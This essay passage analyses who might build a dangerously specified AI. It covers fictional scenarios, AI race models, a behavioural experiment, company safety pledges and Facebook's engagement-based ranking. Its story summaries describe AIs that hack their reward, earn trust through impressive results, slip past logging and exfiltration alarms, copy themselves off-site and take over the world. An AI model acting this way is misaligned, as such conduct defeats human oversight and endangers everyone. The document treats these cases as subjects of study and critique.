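He also thought that a great many groups could build such an AI, including companies, armed forces and black-market organisations, because innovative AI didn't always need much money and people could work on it unobserved. This no longer holds for the most capable models, which a company of 15 people could not afford to train. But it could rent one and give it the same sort of instruction.

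*Universal Paperclips* (2017), a browser game by Frank Lantz, also starts with an ordinary product, but the player takes the role of the AI. At first the player makes paperclips one at a time by clicking a button, then sells them, adjusts the price, and buys wire and advertising. The AI's human supervisors appear mainly as a score called trust, which the player can exchange for more processors or memory.

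The player earns trust by making more paperclips, giving money to the supervisors and, later, curing cancer. With enough trust, the player can release a fleet of "hypnodrones", which ends human control. The player then uses up the Earth and eventually all the matter in the universe. To finish the game, a player has to do all this deliberately, and the only reason to do it is to raise a number at the top of the screen.

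Lantz never shows anyone choosing the objective and leaves the owners' motives to the imagination, though they presumably wanted to sell paperclips. He is more specific about how they fail as supervisors. They could stop at every increase in trust, but each time they see good results, such as a cure for cancer, which would impress almost anyone. An AI that cares about people and an AI that wants more processors would both have a reason to provide the cure, so the supervisors learn very little from it about which kind they have. Google DeepMind's imaginary coding system gains permissions in much the same way, by producing work that looks good to its reviewers.

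### Researchers at large companies

Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, published the story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022. He wanted to see how far a sudden AI takeover could go using only effects that researchers already knew about. The AI's builder is an unnamed employee of MoogleBook, a giant technology company, who studies how to make programs discover better learning methods by themselves.

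A reviewer of the employee's latest paper wants more reliable measurements, which require another experiment. In the story, an international agreement requires a month's notice and an ethics board's approval for any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days. (One petaflop-day is the work of a computer that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day.) A run that large would make the employee miss the deadline for answering the reviewer. His run is below the limit, so he starts it and goes out to the bars of San Francisco.

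Governments set the limit after an accident with a system that used an estimated 75,000 petaflop-days or more. But the rule counts only the computing in a single run, not what went into the datasets and older models the run depends on, so a system as capable as the one in the accident may now need a run of much less than 75,000 petaflop-days. The researcher finds such questions tedious. He complies with the rule, but it no longer provides the protection it was meant to.

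His program, HQU, earns rewards on a huge range of tasks, from playing games to using live websites. MoogleBook includes such tasks because it finds agents more useful than programs that only answer questions. Partly by luck, HQU finds a much better way to learn. It then works out that its reward is a piece of software, which it could set to any value if it controlled the computers. It has also read stories about "Clippy", an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. The stories match its situation so well that it begins to suspect it is Clippy and to do what Clippy would do. HQU breaks into a badly written website, copies itself there, and goes on to take over the world to protect its reward.

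Nobody at MoogleBook gave HQU an instruction as obviously open-ended as Turry's. HQU understands that its designers would call its plan reward hacking, but this doesn't change what it does. Better rewards for individual tasks, such as a video game score, wouldn't have solved the problem, because the training had produced a system that valued the reward itself.

MoogleBook misses several chances to notice:

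- HQU's breakthrough happens at three in the morning, when nobody is watching the logs. Even an attentive observer would have seen only a small bump in the average score.
- The alarms for stolen data don't react when HQU copies 50 terabytes to an outside computer, because the company is used to much bigger transfers.
- HQU's escape leaves behind one strangely long episode with no reward. An auditor would have found this surprising, but there is no auditor.
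- Colleagues in the company's European division have evidence that abilities like HQU's can emerge under a much wider range of conditions than people thought. The researcher hasn't read their draft.

The researcher never finds out what he did. Two days after the escape, he is annoyed to have lost money on a cryptocurrency that HQU has just drained, and pleased that a conference has accepted his paper.

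Gwern also includes a much more careful builder, a national laboratory that runs an even larger system called LevAIthan. The laboratory divides the system into many parts, each less capable than a person. The parts have to communicate in readable language or code, and the laboratory sometimes swaps one for a human to check that they aren't passing hidden messages. LevAIthan detects the takeover and tells its overseers to push the emergency button. They don't have the authority, so they follow procedure and run the analysis again. HQU's copies destroy the laboratory before the analysis is finished. The laboratory's precautions keep LevAIthan from turning against its makers, but they also make it too slow to protect anyone from a less careful company.

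In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable, built by a fictional AI company called Galvanic. Galvanic sets Sable to work overnight on hard mathematics problems, using about 200,000 specialised chips. The assignment is harmless, and nobody asks for paperclips or anything like them. But training has left Sable with goals that its developers didn't choose, and much of its reasoning is in a form that they can't read. Sable escapes, builds up money and influence while people regard it as a useful product, and eventually releases an engineered disease.

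Galvanic is under the usual pressure of a competitive industry, and a slower company might have checked more. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think more checking would have been enough. They think the last good opportunity to prevent the disaster came before Galvanic trained the system.

### Builders that recur and builders that hardly appear

| Story | Builder | Objective | Pressure | Best chance to catch the mistake | Main cause |
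|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With Folded Hands* | A lone inventor | Serve, obey and protect people | Guilt and fear of another war | Before he made the directive unchangeable | Ignorance of what the directive would require |
| *Friendship is Optimal* | A games studio led by an AI expert | Satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies | Fear of worse AIs, plus a toy contract | While she was defining "human" and "consent" | Ignorance, with some haste |
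| Turry, on Wait But Why | A start-up of 15 people | Write and test as many notes as possible | Competitors | When the machine began to improve unexpectedly fast | Haste |
| *Universal Paperclips* | A paperclip business | Make paperclips | Presumably profit | Each time the supervisors gave it more computing power | Commerce |
| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* | A researcher at a technology giant | Reward on many tasks | A publication deadline | During the run, if anyone had been watching | The method, helped by haste |
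| Sable | An AI company | Solve hard problems | Competition in the industry | Before training | The method |

Five of the six builders are businesses or work for one, but only *Universal Paperclips* is mainly about the profit motive. In the other four commercial stories, a business provides the money and sets the deadline, but a university or charity could also have made the fatal error. For example, a researcher anywhere might hurry to answer a reviewer.

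The cause also changes over time. Sledge and Hanna write the goal and get it slightly wrong, and Turry's engineers write one they should have replaced. HQU and Sable acquire their goals in training. This follows the change in how people build AI, from programming a goal to rewarding good performance. The later builders are therefore harder to blame for the wording of a goal, though they are still responsible for starting the run.

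None of the six builders is malicious. This sets the stories apart from the usual film about AI, which Urban sums up as a machine that becomes clever and then decides to turn against people. Armed forces, familiar from films such as *The Terminator*, hardly appear as builders. Urban mentions a military AI built to kill people and improve itself, but adds that experts weren't spending their time on that possibility.

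The six stories also have no character who rents a finished model and gives it a bad instruction, and this absence matters more for comparing real builders. Most of the stories come from a time when renting a model was impossible or unusual. It would also make an awkward plot, because the person giving the instruction has little idea how the machine works. We can therefore learn almost nothing from fiction about deployers, the largest group of people who could now give an AI a bad goal.

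*Who makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal, Drage and McInerney, 2023) studied 142 influential films about AI from 1920 to 2020 and found 116 characters who create it, of whom only nine, or about 8%, were women. The study looked at the creators' gender rather than their employment, so this count can't rank companies against armies or private inventors. But it also discusses how often films portray AI scientists as geniuses. A fictional genius can do alone what would really take a large organisation, so viewers may come to expect that a brilliant individual in a private laboratory will build the dangerous system.

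### What a story can support

A plot needs a small cast and preferably a mistake the reader can see. Hanna writes all the important definitions herself. Robotica breaks a rule in a single scene, after an uneasy silence, though Urban believes the outcome hardly depended on it. Real faults can be much duller, like OpenAI's choice of the boat game's own score as the reward. Failures spread across many organisations, like those Christiano and Critch described, are also hard to turn into fiction. None of the six tells such a story, which would have no villain or turning point and might take decades.

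Several of the six stories draw on the same sources or on one another, so they shouldn't be counted as six independent opinions. Lantz took his premise from Bostrom's thought experiment, and Urban relied heavily on Bostrom's 2014 book. The accident behind the rule in Gwern's story involves a system called FluttershAI, named after another *My Little Pony* character. HQU compares itself with Celest-A.I. by name and reads a review of a game about turning the universe into paperclips. These writers agree that a well-meaning developer is the one to worry about partly because they have read the same things.

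Stories can still answer people who doubt that competent developers would give a powerful machine a silly goal or fail to notice what it was doing. Gwern's researcher makes the second failure easy to believe. He obeys the rules, his employer has alarms, and every decision he makes is one that a tired person with a deadline might make. If someone claims that only gross stupidity could cause such a failure, one coherent counterexample is enough to show otherwise, even an invented one.

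The human decisions in these stories are more convincing than the technical developments, and believable carelessness doesn't make a sudden jump in ability any more likely. Turry goes from practising handwriting to superintelligence within weeks, after being given a few books and articles to read. Gwern concedes that a model of HQU's size was very unlikely to make its breakthrough, and has it get lucky. If machines improve more gradually, Robotica's hour of internet access or an unwatched log causes an embarrassing incident rather than the end of the world.

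A story also can't show how often something would happen. Vivid detail makes a chain of events feel more probable, even though each added detail can only lower the probability of that exact chain. Yudkowsky and Soares openly say that the details of Sable's takeover aren't a prediction. They think many different paths lead to the same end, which is a fair reply, but their argument, not the story, has to support that claim.

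Suppose the disaster in Gwern's story requires six things to go wrong in the same training run, such as a lucky breakthrough, an unwatched log and an alarm that doesn't go off. If each has an independent one in two chance of happening, a given run has a 1 in 64 chance of ending in disaster, and the chance of at least one disaster in 200 runs is about 96%. If each has a one in ten chance instead, those figures fall to one in a million and about 0.02%. Both sets of numbers are invented, and the story is consistent with either.

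People can easily mistake an invented scenario for a real event when it is repeated without being identified as invented. In 2023, many news outlets reported that a US Air Force drone had attacked its own operator in a simulation, but the officer who told the story had been describing a thought experiment.

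## Rival developers: a model of the race and an experiment

In several of the stories, and in the temptation argument, people take a risk because a rival might get there first. But we can't work out from these how much caution a developer would give up, or when it would give up none. With a mathematical model from 2013, we can calculate both exactly under simple assumptions. In 2026, two researchers published an experiment in which people competed in a small version of the race.

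### How much safety the leader gives up

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be very powerful. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

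Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe win. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, and how safe that is depends on the runner-up:

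1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is its chance of success.
3. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*.
4. Overtaking pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.
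5. The leader can therefore keep first place with a safety level of Δ/*e*, or with total safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

The probability of disaster is 1 minus that safety level. If the lead is Δ = 0.2 and enmity is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 1 (total safety) and the probability of disaster is 0. With the same lead, raising enmity to 0.5 lowers the leader's safety to 0.4 and raises the probability of disaster to 0.6. If enmity is 1, safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 0.8.

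In the middle case, the leader is at 0.4. The runner-up would have to drop to just under 0.2 to overtake, which would give it a chance of success of just under 0.2. Staying behind is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake.

The leader is equally skilled in all three cases. In this version of the model, the most capable team always builds the AI, but weaker teams can make that AI much more dangerous by being close behind and hating to lose.

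### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A high μ makes skill matter much more than risk-taking, which lowers the danger in every version of the model. When μ is close to zero, skipping precautions is almost the only way to win, so the teams take none.

Putting μ = 2 and *e* = 1 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

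| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make things worse. When every team knows the others' capabilities, this happens because adding teams narrows the average gap between the best two. That gap is μ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so in this example it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

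However, adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the probability of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a specific reason to cut corners on safety, while a team that knows neither can only go by its average chances. In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It is usually most dangerous when every team knows everyone's capability, although this can be safer than each team knowing only its own when μ and enmity are both low.

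In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" considered complete ignorance close to the real situation, because research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now sell their models to the public and can test one another's, so they know much more about who is ahead, which makes the race more dangerous according to the model.

Enmity is easier to change than technology, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Enmity is probably highest between hostile governments. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that if the United States strives to reach superintelligence first, it risks a race to the bottom on safety, and with it the loss of human control over AI. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing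 to superintelligence. If they're right, American developers could be cutting corners to beat a competitor that isn't racing very hard, and might prompt it to race harder.

### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant's company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between developing their technology safely and unsafely, under these rules:

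- A safe move took the player one step forward, and an unsafe move took them one and a half.
- An unsafe move also paid more in that round. Against a safe rival it earned 2.4 points instead of 1, and against an unsafe rival 2 instead of 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20% chance of ending.
- Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied got half each.
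- A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, players have a strong incentive to play unsafe. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules. If both players always play safe, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them instead plays unsafe just once, that player wins outright with a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. If both always play unsafe, they tie again but can expect only about 7 points each.

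Participants played unsafe in about 64% of the rounds in the group with the 10% maximum and 56% in each of the other two groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that people would play safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. That group played unsafe significantly more often, so participants weren't indifferent to risk, but raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference.

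The results most relevant to rivalry come from an exploratory search for patterns after the registered predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that people tended to match their rival's last move. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds of an unsafe move roughly doubled (1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model). For someone otherwise equally likely to play safe or unsafe, doubling the odds raises the chance of an unsafe move from 50% to 67%.

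Part of this may be because some pairs play more aggressively than others throughout. In another analysis, with a separate baseline for each pair, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds by only about 1.3, and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind tended to play unsafe more often, but the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the four main models that included it. Even in that model, the effect applied to players in pairs where both had just played safe. In the two simpler models, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

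Winners had played unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this. Every player moves at the same speed apart from the extra half step for an unsafe move, so whoever finishes ahead must have made more unsafe moves. The result therefore doesn't show that recklessness helps real developers, who also differ in talent, money and computing power. The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much those differences can matter.

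Another limitation of the experiment is that every participant had a rival, so we can't tell how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay for unsafe moves. People playing for a few pounds may also choose differently from a company with billions at stake. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that one developer's risk-taking spreads to others, even among people with no particular taste for risk.

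### Racing by going faster

The teams in the 2013 model give up precautions. Developers can also give up time, by building more capable systems before anyone has learned how to make them safe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies this second way of racing. (Li Gan is a different economist from Joshua Gans, who modelled the paperclip AI.)

Gan considers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy what all of them have built. A laboratory that speeds up gets the whole benefit but bears only part of the extra danger.

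In Gan's main scenario, three competing laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they all had to follow one rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the probability would be about 4%. The contest for the market is one of two causes of this gap, and its share depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, and for 44% in a milder scenario that starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe.

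Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The numbers therefore aren't evidence that real laboratories are moving so fast or that the danger is so high. They also depend on delay being useful, which it is in Gan's model because researchers keep learning about safety while they wait. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff could mean more months of living with dangerous systems.

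Gan also finds that if one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the danger falls much less than under a common rule. If every laboratory published all its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and the race would stop. This is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because that finding concerns knowing that a rival is close rather than having everything the rival has. Gan recognises that real open-source releases fall well short of full, immediate publication, because they arrive late and leave some research private.

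### When competition makes products safer

Competition doesn't always reduce safety. Makers of cars and baby products advertise how safe their products are because customers will pay for safety. An AI developer whose agents delete customers' files or leak their data will presumably lose business to one whose agents don't. Competition can also drive some developers out. In the 2013 model, having fewer teams usually lowers the danger, although in practice the remaining teams may compete harder. A developer also has little reason to skimp on safety if it is so far ahead or behind that extra effort wouldn't change the result.

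Some evidence suggests that developers copy each other's good practices. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more capable models, hoping to start what it called a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

But customers reward only the safety they want and can recognise. When Ford offered seat belts as an optional extra in the 1950s, very few buyers paid for them. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Developers may race even when they bear the risk themselves. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, and participants still chose the unsafe option most of the time.

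So the objection is strongest for faults that annoy the paying customer and soon become obvious. A poorly specified objective can cause such faults, but it can also produce a system that customers like even though it harms them or someone else.

### Pledges to pause

Changes to frontier developers' safety pledges offer a rough test of the race models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Some now make their response depend on what competitors do.

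Anthropic's change is the easiest to follow. Under its original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July, commits the company to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

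- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It will then delay as needed to match their precautions.

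A "highly capable" model here is roughly one that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In other situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing but doesn't promise to.

Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead closely resembles the result of the 2013 model, in which a leader takes full precautions if its lead is large enough and gives some up if it isn't. Anthropic gives a similar explanation, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. One of its executives told *TIME*, in an interview quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

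OpenAI had already made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it wrote in its updated framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line had drawn criticism. According to The Decoder, OpenAI would adjust its requirements only if the overall level of risk did not increase.

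Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss pledges, but their rules imply that a safety pledge by one company can reduce the risk of disaster. In the case above, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, so racing leads to disaster with a probability of 80%. If the leader pledged total safety and everyone believed it, the runner-up could win with a safety level of just under 0.8, and the probability of disaster would fall to about 20%. But the leader would lose the race, which at this level of enmity it regards as no better than a disaster, so it would be very tempted to drop the pledge.

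The result reverses if there is a third team exactly as capable as the runner-up. Once the leader has stepped back, the other two are level, so each takes fewer precautions than the other until neither takes any and disaster is certain. Anthropic's argument therefore holds if several less careful developers are close together behind it. It is much weaker if there is only one, or if the others would also slow down, as Gan partly expects.

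There are reasons not to read too much into the retreat. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several members of its review panel share its concerns. But the public policies of Anthropic and OpenAI support the institute's account of those two companies. Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition for its retreat. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger level, governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

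Weakening a promise is also different from acting unsafely. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals went ahead. The change shows how the company expects to behave under pressure, but we can't yet compare that with what it does.

Companies seem willing to slow down together. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three set the condition that several leading companies in several countries stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and none offered to go first. In September, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has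 no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

### Unsafe does not mean badly specified

All this evidence is about safety in general, and a developer can be unsafe without giving its AI a bad objective. In the 2013 model, safety is the probability that nothing goes disastrously wrong. A team might lower it by not protecting its model from thieves, or by not stopping customers from using it to make weapons. In the experiment, participants who press the "unsafe" button move faster but risk losing money. Gan interprets the danger as misalignment, arguing that more capable models are more likely to pursue goals their developers didn't intend, but nothing in the equations represents an objective. Anthropic's policy covers chemical and biological weapons as well as misaligned models.

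A race could still make a poorly specified maximiser more likely. A developer in a hurry may pick whichever proxy is quickest to measure, or keep an early objective that it meant to replace, as Turry's engineers did. It may also shorten the tests that would have exposed the fault, or give the system more access before anyone understands how it behaves.

How much extra time would help depends on where bad goals come from. It should help a good deal if the cause is careless choices. But if the cause is the training method, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, extra time would help only if people used it to find a better method. Developers can also specify goals badly without a race, as OpenAI did when it chose the wrong reward for its boat-racing program.

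Rivalry is therefore better evidence about whether a frontier developer would catch a bad objective in time than about whether it would choose one. Connecting the two would require a case where a company under pressure from a competitor skipped or overruled a check that could have shown its system was pursuing the wrong goal.

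## Companies that optimise for engagement and approval: Facebook and ChatGPT

At Facebook from 2018 and at OpenAI in April 2025, some staff had doubts about a system that was doing well on the company's main measures, but each company trusted the measures. The race models lack an example of a company overruling a check on its system's goal, and these cases come close to providing one. But both companies were responding less to a named rival than to a number they used as a proxy for what users wanted. Facebook feared that people were losing interest in the site, and OpenAI went ahead because the first users seemed to like the new model.

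### How Facebook scored a post

Facebook's News Feed once showed posts in chronological order, but an algorithm now ranks them separately for each user. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, announced that the feed's new aim was to help people interact with friends and family, because research suggested that this was better for their well-being than passively watching videos. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

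*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, reports a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company wanted one number that would serve both this motive and its public one, and called it "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

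Facebook couldn't measure meaning directly, so it gave points to things people did on the site. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") earned five, as did resharing a post without adding text. A significant comment or a message earned 30. Facebook adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

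Facebook designed this proxy fairly carefully. According to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, it asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and used the answers to tune its weights. One finding was that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about whether they did so through a comment or a share.

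To rank the feed, the algorithm predicts how likely a particular user is to respond to a post in each way. It multiplies each probability *p* by the points *w* for that response and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The real formula is far longer, and Facebook has said that its software can take account of more than 10,000 signals, but three terms are enough to show how the formula can go wrong. The example below uses the reported points and made-up probabilities for two posts: a guide to fitting a child's car seat and a post that insults people from the next town.

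| Response | Points | Car-seat guide | Insulting post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% → 0.20 | 5% → 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% → 0.10 | 6% → 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.5% → 0.15 | 4% → 1.20 |
| **Score** | | **0.45** | **1.55** |

The insulting post scores more than three times as high as the guide, so it appears first. The guide would get more responses, about 225 for every 1,000 people who saw it compared with 150 for the insulting post, but it scores lower because most of those responses are likes.

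The formula gives an argument in the comments as much weight as a conversation between friends. It can even count a complaint as a request for more. Merrill and Oremus (*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, 2021) found in documents they studied for the *Washington Post* that Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although this would make Facebook show them similar posts more often.

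### What Facebook's staff warned about

In 2017, a year before it announced MSI, Facebook began counting an emoji reaction as five likes. Early on, a staff member wrote that favouring controversial posts could open "the door to more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently", and a colleague replied that it was possible.

In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. But by August the company's tests showed that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, the figure that mattered most to the business.

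That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its ranking rewarded divisive material. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed struggled to find readers for its pieces on animals and self-care. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion, finding that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured.

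According to an internal report of April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the change in ranking. The algorithm could only choose among posts that people had already written, so by itself it had limited power to make politics nastier. But publishers and parties worked out what scored well and wrote more of it, so people outside Facebook who had never seen the formula did a good part of the optimising.

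Facebook changed the ranking in steps:

- In 2018 it reduced every emoji reaction from five likes to four.
- In April 2019 it introduced a way to demote posts that attracted a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Later that year it turned down proposals to make "angry" count for less.
- In spring 2020 it removed one part of the formula for posts about health and civic matters. This part had boosted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares.
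- Later in 2020 it cut all the reactions to one and a half likes. In September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.
- In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the spring change to other kinds of post. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Hagey and Horwitz take this as a worry about engagement. It was also a strange test, because Facebook had adopted MSI as a stand-in for healthy interaction. Staff now had evidence that some of what MSI counted was unhealthy, but they could remove it only if they could do so without materially lowering MSI.

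Even the demotions sometimes failed. Facebook usually demoted a bad post by halving its score. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts had scores as high as a billion. A post with a score that high would stay at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. According to one document Merrill and Oremus describe, users' activity on the site was unaffected. So Facebook had put off this fix for years to avoid a drop in activity that turned out to be negligible. The fix was also only partial, because posts still earn points for comments. In the example above, the insulting post gets most of its score from comments, so it still scores 1.25 with the emoji term set to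 zero, well ahead of the guide.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone rejected the idea that a ranking change caused the world's divisions, pointing out that some had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an "integrity team" to deal with this. His description of the problem is reasonable, but the integrity team had proposed the changes that management refused or delayed.

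The magazine Reason made a different objection. Every emoji got the same boost, and people clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry". The formula therefore rewarded far more affection than anger, which is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook singled out anger for promotion. But the data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on toxic posts and misinformation, so a boost that suited the typical post could still promote the worst ones.

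### What happened when researchers changed the feed

The documents record what Facebook's staff believed, and Frances Haugen, the former product manager who leaked them, was not a neutral source. Experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds are better evidence of what the ranking does.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, ran the best-known one in partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave some volunteers a feed with the newest posts first and left others with the usual algorithm. The main figures are in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*:

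- Volunteers with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average US user. Those with the newest posts first spent 37% more, which works out at about a fifth less time.
- On Facebook, posts with uncivil content fell by 43% when the algorithm was off. They had made up about 3% of the feed.
- Posts from untrustworthy sources, also about 3% of the feed, rose by 69%.
- Political polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

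The algorithm kept people on the site and showed them more uncivil content, but it also seemed to show them less from unreliable sources. Three months without it didn't change their politics.

Emergency changes that Meta made to the ranking around the election may explain much of the result about unreliable sources. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that there were 63 of these changes, some meant to suppress false claims of voter fraud. The volunteers with the usual feed were therefore getting an unusually cautious version of it. Using separate data from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in this period.

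The trial also began the same month Facebook set the weight on anger to zero. It can't show what the 2018 formula did at full strength, or what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once and publishers stopped writing for the algorithm. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the project's independence, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda".

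A companion trial tested the staff's suspicions about reshares by removing reshares from volunteers' feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 31%, which supports those suspicions. But political news fell by more than half, the volunteers knew less about current events, and their polarisation did not change significantly.

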